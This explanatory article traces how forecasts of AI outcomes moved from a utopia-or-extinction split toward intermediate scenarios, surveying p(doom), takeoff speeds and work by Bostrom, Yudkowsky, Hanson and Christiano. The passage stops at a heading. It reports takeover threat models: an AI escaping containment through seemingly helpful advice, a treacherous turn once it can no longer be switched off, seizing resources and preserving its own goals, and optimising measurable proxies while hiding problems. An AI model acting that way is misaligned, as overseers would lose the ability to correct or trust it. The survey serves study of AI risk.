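# How expectations of AI outcomes moved from utopia or extinction toward intermediate scenarios

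## What does it mean to say that expected AI outcomes are bimodal?

In statistics, a bimodal distribution has two separate peaks. The word is usually applied to the older expectation that artificial intelligence (AI) would lead to one of two extremes. Since around 2000, writers have discussed what would happen to humanity if AI matched human abilities and then far exceeded them. Much of the early writing described two likely endings: a superb future, free of disease and poverty, or human extinction. Later writers gave more room to outcomes in between, in which many AIs compete, people slowly lose their influence, flawed arrangements become permanent, or societies cope imperfectly.

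### Two peaks

A forecast of AI outcomes spreads probability over many possible futures, from worthless to the best possible. The forecast is bimodal if most of the probability is near those two extremes and very little is in between. A forecast of next year's harvest, by contrast, would usually have one peak, with a middling yield most likely and much smaller or larger yields less likely. The two peaks of a bimodal forecast can differ in height. A pessimist may put 95% of the probability near the worthless end and 5% near the best, and an optimist may do the reverse, but both give almost none to intermediate outcomes.

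The undated essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* summarises the standard story on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI, and warns that the summary is extremely simplified. In that story, somebody builds an incredibly powerful AI, and the result is something close to utopia if they have solved the problem of its goals, or everyone's death if they have not. The probability distribution for the value of the future therefore has peaks near 0% and near 100%. The essay's author gives more probability to the values in between, mainly because they expect the future to remain a compromise among many parties, including individual humans.

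Some writers also use "bimodal" to describe disagreement between people. *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* describes survey answers on AI extinction as bimodal, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from a similar split, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Such disagreement doesn't show the shape of any one person's forecast. If a thousand people all give extinction 20% and utopia 80%, each has a bimodal forecast, but a chart of their extinction estimates has a single spike. The chart would have two humps if half of them said 2% and half said 95%, even if none of them believed in utopia.

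### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for this with the test batteries psychologists use on humans. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a somewhat more demanding concept, "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

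Alignment means making an AI pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It can fail even if the AI has no malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence for policymakers, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead of collecting it. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good future, since an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is also aligned. Growiec and Prettner use the word more narrowly, only for AI whose goals fit the long-run flourishing of humankind.

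In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control of the world against humans' will. Growiec and Prettner again use a broader definition, which includes people voluntarily handing over decisions to AI to cut costs or keep up with competitors.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so people can be alive and well fed after one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives two examples: a global totalitarian regime that never falls, and a misaligned superintelligence that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens* the way humans conserve giant pandas. The exact definition is still disputed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. If prospects are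 what matter, she asks whether the loss that counts is of potential or of expected value. For example, a civilisation that could still recover but almost certainly won't has kept its potential but lost most of its expected value.

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. People often quote the number without saying what it covers. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally includes extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose their say over the future. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists other possible meanings: AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after AGI arrives, or soon after superintelligence arrives. Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) typically refers to extinction this century, but they include permanent disempowerment in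 their own formula.

Ordinary usage is also unsettled. About 80% of the 21 people who answered one of the *Quick polls on AGI doom* did not count disempowerment as doom. That sample is tiny and self-selected, but the wording of large surveys creates the same difficulty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who fears extinction within the decade and someone who fears a long, peaceful subjection can therefore give the same probability.

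### Route, ending and value

Talk of bimodal outcomes runs together the route by which change comes, the ending it leads to, and the value that the ending holds.

The older stories mostly described sudden change, but most of the well-known gradual scenarios also end in an extreme outcome rather than an intermediate one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Both end in existential catastrophe by definition. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described both a slow catastrophe and a sudden breakdown, and he counted both as failure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique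 of the gradual scenarios, also classes them as existential risk.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without an AI revolt. Firms, states and cultural producers replace people with more competitive AI, one decision at a time, and institutions that served people because they needed human labour gradually stop doing so. This process could go two ways. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, but gradually lose influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction.

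Sudden changes can also lead to intermediate outcomes. An AI-assisted coup might take only a few days and install a permanent dictator. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the value of a stable global dictatorship could fall anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted.

An intermediate outcome is a *lasting* state of the world, well short of the best possible and well above extinction or worthlessness. A long, messy transition doesn't make an outcome intermediate, so thirty years of muddle followed by extinction still counts as extinction. This means people can change their expectations of how AI will unfold without changing their forecast of where things end. For example, a researcher who once expected extinction in an afternoon, and now expects it to take forty years, still forecasts extinction.

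Two people can agree on exactly what will happen and still disagree about how good it is. If AIs took the rest of the reachable universe and left humans the solar system, in peace and plenty, many people would call that a happy ending. It would also be a permanent loss of nearly everything humanity might have had. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a forum discussion, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers even moderate permanent disempowerment. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), suggesting that the step from today's world to a common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from that utopia to the best feasible future. On that scale, an outcome most people would call superb ranks near the bottom. Some futures may also be worse than no future, if they contain suffering on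 an astronomical scale, so a complete scale would need negative values.

### Two forecasters with the same p(doom)

Take two people, Nadia and Tom, who both give extinction 20%. Nadia gives the remaining 80% to a superb future. Tom gives 60% to a middling future and 20% to a superb one. Score extinction at 0, the middling future at 50 and the superb one at 100. The expected value of each forecast is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its probability:

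- Nadia: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80
- Tom: 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 50

Anyone who asks them only for p(doom) hears "20%" twice and misses a gap of 30 points. (Nadia's 80 is an average over two piles. She does not expect any actual future to be worth 80.)

Nadia's and Tom's different expectations affect what each of them should work on. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise Nadia's expected value by 20 points and leave nothing more to gain. Tom's surviving futures average 62.5, so eliminating that risk would raise his expected value by 12.5 points, while turning every mediocre future into an excellent one would raise it by 30. MacAskill does the same arithmetic with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival then adds 2 points, while making the surviving future perfect adds 72. These calculations assume that a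 world rescued from extinction would do as well as any other surviving world. MacAskill doubts this, because a world that needs rescuing is more likely to be uncoordinated and poorly managed.

Tom's expected value and the shape of his forecast both depend on the middling future's score of 50. If it scores 5 instead, his expected value drops to 23, with 80 of his counters at or near the left end of the line and 20 at the right. If it scores 95, his expected value rises to 77, with 20 counters on the left and 80 at or near the right. Either way, his forecast of value now has two peaks, although the probabilities he gives to events have not changed. A claim known as Dichotomy holds that possible futures cluster at near-zero value or at one very high value, whatever anyone does.

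Growiec and Prettner offer a more detailed version of the same problem. They build p(doom) from four probabilities: *p*₁, that transformative AI arrives; *p*₂, that it then takes over, in their wide sense; *p*₃, that it is misaligned when it does; and *p*₄, that an AI with good goals at the start is not "corrigible", meaning that it fails to correct those goals as circumstances and knowledge change. Doom follows from misalignment at the outset or from misalignment that develops later:

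p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

They then pick values for the four probabilities that roughly reproduce the p(doom) of various public figures, but warn that the individual values are their own illustrations. Multiplying out the remaining branches for three of these scenarios gives the following percentages.

| Scenario in Growiec and Prettner | No transformative AI | Transformative AI, no takeover | Takeover by aligned, corrigible AI | Doom |
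|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50 | 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 0 | 70 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 0 | 20 | 64.8 | 15.2 |

The three doom figures are within five points of one another, but the most likely future differs. It is more of the same in "Radically Agnostic", faster growth with humans still in charge in "Machines of Loving Grace", and an explosion of wealth under AI rule in "Grok Will Know Better". The tree is limited because it allows only abundance or doom after an AI takeover, so all the intermediate outcomes are in the branches without one. It leaves out the possibility that a partly aligned AI could take over and leave people a tolerable world.

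### Whose expectations

A few fairly small groups hold these expectations. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe, wrote many of the scenarios. Longtermist philosophers, including Bostrom, MacAskill and Toby Ord, give great weight to effects on the far future and supplied much of the vocabulary of existential risk. The third group is forecasters, who bring practice from other questions. They include "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, and users of Metaculus, a platform that pools forecasts. Their practice helps less than usual with extinction, because a forecaster can safely predict survival if, as a caveat quoted by Growiec and Prettner puts it, points won't matter if everybody dies.

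Machine-learning researchers, who build and study AI systems in general, are a comparison group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who find the whole idea silly may not bother to read about it. Economists often already hold intermediate views and think that fears of extinction and hopes of explosive growth are both exaggerated, so a moderate forecast from an economist is not evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

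Mixing these groups can make expectations appear to shift when they haven't. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question and gave a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap to factors including the audience's self-selection, changes in the question, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. A good test of whether expectations have shifted would ask similar people the same question at different dates, and would cover intermediate outcomes as well as catastrophic ones.

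## Why did early writers expect either a superb outcome or extinction?

Early writers expected one of two extremes because of an argument that several of them developed over about half a century. According to this argument, an AI that could improve itself would become superintelligent so fast that it would pull ahead of every rival, and its goals would then decide the future. If those goals were even slightly wrong, nearly everything people value would disappear, but if they were right, the AI would use its power to end disease, poverty and perhaps death.

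The idea that machines might quickly overtake people is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments.

### Machines that design better machines

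In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought that people would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century, and that after that they would never need to invent anything else.

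The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added dates and a reason to expect rapid change. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Natural selection tests solutions through the survival or death of animals, whereas people can test plans in their heads, often thousands of times faster. Vinge expected that machines would run such tests faster still and bring about a change as large as the rise of humankind, perhaps within a month or two of the first such machine appearing, or within a day or two.

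Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature, expresses the speed of this process as a ratio. A system's intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, *O*, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

At first human engineers supply the effort, *O*. Once the system does most of the work on itself, *O* rises with its intelligence, *I*. If the difficulty, *R*, then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if d*I*/d*t* = *I*² and *I* starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. But if each improvement makes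 the next one much harder, *R* rises faster than *O* and growth slows. Good's mechanism is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff, where "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes, hours or days.

In a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) thought that AI was most likely to advance in sharp jumps. He saw no reason why it should climb slowly up the scale of intelligence and then stop at the human level. If he was right, laws, schools and firms will not have a long period of roughly human-level AI in which to adjust.

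### One system with no rivals

A lead matters more when takeoff is fast. A project six months ahead of its competitors would finish a week-long takeoff before any of them started. If takeoff lasted thirty years, they would stay close behind and could copy, buy or steal most of what the project learned. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others a "decisive strategic advantage".

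A very clever program still needs some way to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes one route, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, gets laboratories to make proteins it has designed, and uses them to build molecular machines, all within about a week. He admitted that he had imagined this scenario, but argued that a mind running a million times faster than ours would have some 19,500 years of thinking time in that week and might well find a better route.

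An AI with the option of taking over would also need a reason to do so. In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky compared two choices for an AI that does not care about people. Sharing its technology and trading might earn it 10 units of whatever it values, while taking over the universe might earn it 1,000. An AI that chooses the larger amount becomes a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the highest level with no rival. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives a democratic world government as one example.

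Vinge doubted that developers could keep such a system locked up while they studied it. He asked readers to imagine a prisoner confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

Tom Adamczewski points out in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that much else in *Superintelligence* depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If progress is gradual, developers can find and correct faults in weak systems before they build strong ones, but after a sudden jump they may be unable to recover from their first serious mistake. A jump also makes a "treacherous turn" more likely, in which an AI behaves well while people can still switch it off and stops behaving well once they can't. So a fast takeoff removes both the rivals that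 might have restrained the leading system and the non-fatal accidents that might have taught people to build a better one.

### Goals that are wrong, or nearly right

Bostrom's next premise is that a system of almost any intelligence could pursue almost any final goal. He adds that, whatever its goal, an AI will usually achieve it better if it stays in operation, keeps that goal unchanged, becomes smarter and acquires more resources. In an early example from his 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, stressed that no malice is involved, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI may have other uses for those resources.

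Giving the AI a modest goal doesn't obviously help. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that aims to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has some reason to gather more resources and check again. If this is right, we can't count on a powerful AI to pursue its own odd projects and leave humanity alone. This argument is weaker for an AI that cares about people a little, because keeping everyone comfortable would take only a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources.

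That leaves the possibility that developers get an AI's goals mostly right and produce a mostly good future. Yudkowsky rejected it in *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that leaving out a single ingredient of human values can empty the future of worth. He gives three examples:

- An AI that lacks only the human dislike of boredom might replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time.
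- An AI that values pleasant feelings, but not the things they are about, might enjoy the sense of making discoveries without discovering anything.
- An AI that values everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

The disagreement is about how the ingredients of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI gets nine perfectly right and omits one. The value of the future is 0.9 if it is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Yudkowsky thought that some ingredients work like factors in a product, but not all, since he wrote that only some omissions would be fatal. He acknowledged that he was giving the conclusion without the full defence, which would have meant revisiting about three quarters of his earlier posts.

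This premise is a major reason early writers expected one extreme or the other. Someone could accept a fast takeoff and an all-powerful singleton and still expect a middling future, if they thought goals that were 90% right would produce a world 90% as good. The premise is also a judgement of value rather than a prediction of events.

### The same power used well

The hopeful ending uses the same premises about power. A singleton with good goals would have no rivals to fight, and its science and industry would move at its own pace. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate this power when they ask whether AI could cure cancer, because an AI that could reprogram living cells would cure cancer as a special case, along with diabetes and other diseases. Vinge described the dream of a willing servant a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant every safe wish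 and still have 99.9% of its time left over.

Several of these writers wanted superintelligence built soon. Good wrote, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Bostrom argued in 2002 that early superintelligence was desirable because it would help with other dangers, especially self-replicating nanotechnology, which he considered a likelier cause of extinction than AI.

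The argument does not determine how likely each outcome is. In his early monograph *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky asks whether AI will be benevolent or malevolent and proposes designs meant to make it benevolent. The Singularity Institute said that its job was not to predict a good or bad result, since intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already settled. A writer could therefore accept the whole argument and be either optimistic or pessimistic, depending on how hard they thought it would be to give an AI the right goals.

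### Survivors in a diminished world

Although the argument has two endings, the early writers who made it described many more. Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He pictured a post-human world that still had uses for minds of roughly human ability, some of them as components in larger systems, doing nothing but processing signals. He also described a future in which computers become very powerful but superhuman intelligence never arrives, and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress.

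Vinge was ambivalent even about his best case. In it, humans become their own successors and live indefinitely, but their minds grow, merge and copy themselves until little is left of the separate self. He wrote that this looked like many of our happiest dreams from one angle, but a lot like his worst case from another. He thought the new era would be too different to judge by the usual ideas of good and evil.

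Bostrom's 2002 paper has the most systematic list of existential risks, sorted into four categories. It uses "posthuman" for a civilisation with abilities far beyond ours and "upload" for a human mind running on a computer.

| Category | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligence with badly chosen goals annihilates humankind |
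| Crunch | Human life continues but never reaches a posthuman stage | A world government uses advanced surveillance to stop progress for good |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value | Uploads and AIs compete until only the most efficient remain |

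People or their successors survive in most of these examples. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs, but he gave shrieks "substantial probability". He listed a badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek. It ranks fourth among the bangs, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In the shriek version, it takes over and carries out faulty goals without necessarily killing everyone.

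However, all four categories count as existential disasters. The paper's practical rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids such a disaster. Anyone following the rule sorts futures into only two groups, with a stable dictatorship in the same group as human extinction. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* improves the classification but keeps the same broad definition.

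### Worlds with many powers

These writers also discussed multipolar worlds, in which several AIs, firms or states hold power and none dominates. The appendix to Bostrom's 2002 paper explains how competition in such a world could destroy what people care about. Uploads and AIs can copy themselves almost instantly, so they evolve much faster than humans. Some spend part of their resources on unproductive activities, which Bostrom calls hobbies, and those that spend nothing on hobbies grow faster. If property rights are nearly perfect, the hobbyists keep what they have but own a shrinking share of the total. If property rights are weaker, they lose what they have and die out. A society could tax the non-hobbyists to offset their advantage, but societies without the tax would eventually outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that a singleton might be the only way to prevent this.

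Hanson thought a world of many powers was much more likely than one dominated by a single AI. In the 2008 debate he used the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would then help them build even better ones. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It had a long head start and a plan for improving itself, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also noted that farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly than earlier transitions had, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. He found it hardest to believe that an AI's abilities might double in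 an hour.

Yudkowsky replied that whether one competitor could pull far ahead depended on the technology. In a smooth landscape, no one does, even if competitors keep their discoveries to themselves. In a steeper one, someone will dominate unless competitors share what they know. In a landscape with cliffs, a single discovery can enable its owner to take over the world, even if competitors shared all their earlier discoveries. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the steeper landscape and AI to the one with cliffs. Engelbart's case is some evidence against him, but people had to improve Engelbart's tools by hand, and the dispute was about tools that could improve themselves.

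The two also disagreed about what to hope for. Hanson warned that if a project announced a plan for its AI to take over the world, everyone else would see it as a declaration of war. Yudkowsky had considered a multipolar world, one without a singleton, but he ranked it near the worst outcomes and called it "obviously abhorrent". He expected its inhabitants to waste most of the universe on seizing and defending resources, and he feared that nobody could stop a sadist from torturing vast numbers of captive minds in a remote star system. If AI turned out to be unable to improve itself quickly, he would have wanted uploads to set up a common constitution under majority control.

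*Superintelligence* devotes a chapter to multipolar worlds. Bostrom compares human workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, once machines could do their work more cheaply. Wages could likewise fall below what a person needs to live on. People who own capital could still become very rich, because the economy would grow enormously and nearly all of its income would go to them. Digital workers would fare worse, since their owners could copy them until each one earned only enough to pay for the hardware it runs on. Competition might even replace conscious minds with unconscious processes, leaving a technologically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom adds that a multipolar world might not last, since one power could pull ahead later or the powers could unite by treaty.

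By 2017 the variety of possible endings had become a subject in itself. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a popular book by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story based on Good's argument. A secretive team builds Prometheus, an AI that is poor at social skills but extraordinarily good at programming AI systems. The book then lists twelve possible aftermaths. Humans die out in three of them: AIs get rid of humans, AIs gently replace humans as their accepted heirs, or humanity destroys itself before it builds a superintelligence.

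Humans survive in the other nine endings, on very different terms. In two, they live alongside AIs, either under secure property rights or in a society that has abolished property. In three, an AI rules them kindly, protects them while staying hidden, or intervenes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. In another, they keep a superintelligence captive and use its inventions, and in another, an AI keeps some of them as if in a zoo. In the last two, a surveillance state bans research into superintelligence, or society goes back to pre-industrial life. Tegmark gave these endings no probabilities and invited readers to decide which they would prefer. The list shows that an author who took the intelligence explosion seriously could leave the ending open, but not that he expected a middling future.

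### How much was the readers' simplification?

Among these writers, Yudkowsky came closest to predicting that outcomes would cluster at the two extremes. He held that a future without reliably inherited human values would contain "almost nothing of worth", and he considered sharp jumps in intelligence the dominant probability. But he declined to give narrow confidence intervals, and he wanted a strategy that would leave people no worse off if the jumps never came. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to have a good chance of becoming a singleton, but he also described many outcomes in which people survive. His two categories follow from his definition of a catastrophe, not from a belief that only two outcomes were possible. Good and Vinge fit the two-outcome view least, since Good's argument concerns the intelligence explosion far more than its aftermath, and Vinge doubted that the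 concepts of good and bad would still apply.

Popular retellings tended to drop the conditions. "If takeoff is fast, and if one system gains control, then nearly everything depends on its goals" became "AI will either save us or kill us". They also treated "existential catastrophe" as meaning extinction, although Bostrom had defined it to include permanent failures that people survive. Good was quoted selectively too. His definition of the ultraintelligent machine is, according to Gizmodo, rarely left out of discussions of AI, but his remark about human survival usually is. Even Adamczewski, in a careful summary, attributes the worry that competition could erode human values to other, more recent writers, though Bostrom had given it an appendix in 2002.

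## How did gradual progress and many competing AIs change the scenarios?

Between about 2016 and 2021, several researchers stopped assuming, as the classic argument had, that AI would suddenly surpass human ability and that a single system would then dominate. They expected strong AI to spread through the economy over some years, with many firms and states owning it. Their failure scenarios have more actors and more warning signs, but most still end with people dead or powerless.

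### A slow takeoff can be quick

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% in four successive years. Over those four years it slightly more than doubles, so takeoff is slow even if output doubles again in the fifth year. If growth instead stays at 3% for four years and then jumps to 100%, takeoff is fast.

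"Slow" is a misleading word for the takeoff Christiano expected. He was thinking of a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. The wiki of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists Christiano's test beside Bostrom's categories. He expected AI that could make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could make it grow by 100%. In his sense of a slow takeoff, AI changes the world sooner than in a fast one, because systems well short of superintelligence are already doing a great deal.

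His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an AI that is superb at designing chips, someone will build one that is fairly good at it. Chip companies will use that AI to make the easy improvements before the superb one arrives.

People who expect a fast takeoff often point to human evolution, because human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet humans built cities and rockets. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for technological ability, so large gains were available once selection began to favour it. AI developers constantly try to make their systems more useful, so they should leave fewer such gains undiscovered.

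Yudkowsky was not persuaded. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he replied that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once somebody has found the right quantity to plot, but not to the people living through it. In late 2021 the two men struggled to find near-term events on which their views gave different odds. One they did find was an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano at first gave it less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's view only slightly, since Christiano had warned that he couldn't easily base this forecast on a trend line. The dispute has continued, with later signs of faster progress.

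Other critics objected to using economic output at all, because people could pass the point of no return before growth speeds up. For example, an AI could take control of crucial computer systems while most of the economy was still running as before. The economy might then never reach either doubling.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead matters less when takeoff is slow, as the classic argument already implied. If a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both projects' systems double in ability every four years, the leader's system is 9% better. If they double every month, it is 64 times as good. A 9% advantage might be enough to win a contract, but it is hard to see how it would let a project take over the world.

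The leader's rivals would also be better equipped. The classic story has a superintelligence emerge into a world much like today's, but in a slow takeoff, banks, armies and police forces would already use systems nearly as capable, which might detect or resist it.

Gradual progress and competition among many AIs make a single dominant system less likely, but one could still emerge. A commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that companies run by AI might merge much more easily than human companies, because AIs could adopt a shared goal or become copies of one another. Some countries might forbid such mergers, but others might permit them to gain an edge, until one AI ran a whole national economy and could dominate everyone else.

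Expectations about takeoff also affect how people should prepare. If one team will suddenly hold all the power, it is crucial that this team gets the technical details right. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that if takeoff will be slow, people should put less effort into perfecting every detail in advance and more into being able to steer governments and companies as the new technologies arrive.

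### Copied minds and hired services

Hanson, who had argued against a single winner in 2008, described a future with many competing minds in detail in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). In it, "ems" (emulations), which are uploads made by scanning human brains, take over nearly all jobs. Like the digital workers in Bostrom's multipolar world, they earn little more than the cost of their hardware. Hanson expected most ems to descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive people and to think perhaps a thousand times faster than a human. Their economy might double every month or so.

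Ordinary humans no longer work in this world, and those without shares or land depend on charity or insurance. Hanson thought that lives near subsistence could still be worth living, so his future falls between utopia and catastrophe. He guessed that the age of ems could be over in a year or two, which would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em, and he did not claim to know what would follow.

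In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI needs to resemble a mind. Studies of superintelligence had usually assumed a rational agent pursuing a goal, an idea that theorists first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler started from the tasks that AI systems perform. One system translates documents, another checks software and a third designs circuits. Each has a bounded job, and people can combine them as a company combines contractors.

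*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop, argues that research and development consists of tasks, and that AI will automate more and more of them, including those involved in developing AI, so technology will improve itself. Drexler expects the eventual result to be a set of services that covers everything people want done, including creating new services. The world as a whole would then have the general intelligence that earlier writers had placed inside one machine.

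Drexler's picture keeps Good's feedback loop, and improvement could even be very fast, but it removes the single agent that the loop was supposed to produce. The outcome remains open, because the people who hire the services could still use them for conquest, or compete until nobody was in control.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), an essay written after several conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. A common objection is that customers will want agents, because someone who wants more money would rather tell one system to earn it than assemble and supervise a dozen services. Developers have since built systems that work on open-ended tasks with little supervision. Looking back after four years, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out unlike anything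 he had anticipated.

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) describes how people could lose control in a slow takeoff if they fail to build AI that tries to do what they intend. He explained in the comments that his median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The first part distinguishes tasks an AI can learn by trial and error from tasks it can't. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, an AI can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but to help him decide whether he *should* vote for her, it needs to understand what would be good for him and for society. The same difference exists between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources. Machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure over short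 periods, so it will push society towards those.

At first this works well. Companies become more profitable, police forces receive fewer complaints, and people actually get richer. Then the measures stop reflecting what they were supposed to track. Police reduce complaints by suppressing them, and advisers convince investors who want to do good that their money is doing so, whether or not it is.

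People notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the system grows more complicated, they need AI to find those measures too, and this AI also learns by pursuing something measurable. A country that slows down sharply falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because the process looks so much like ordinary lobbying and corruption.

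Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the AIs to 100 billion employees who do almost all the work. Their employers can't easily reverse course, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose it.

Many readers thought the first part described an intermediate outcome. It closes with humanity's present values surviving as one weak force among many while civilisation spreads to the stars, and the news site Vox described the scenario as not precisely extinction, only irrelevance. Christiano later admitted that the first part was misleading in this respect, its closing sentence most of all. He expected a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, so his gradual scenario had an ending close to the old one. He had concentrated on the earlier period because it contained the last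 chances to change course.

### Systems that fail together

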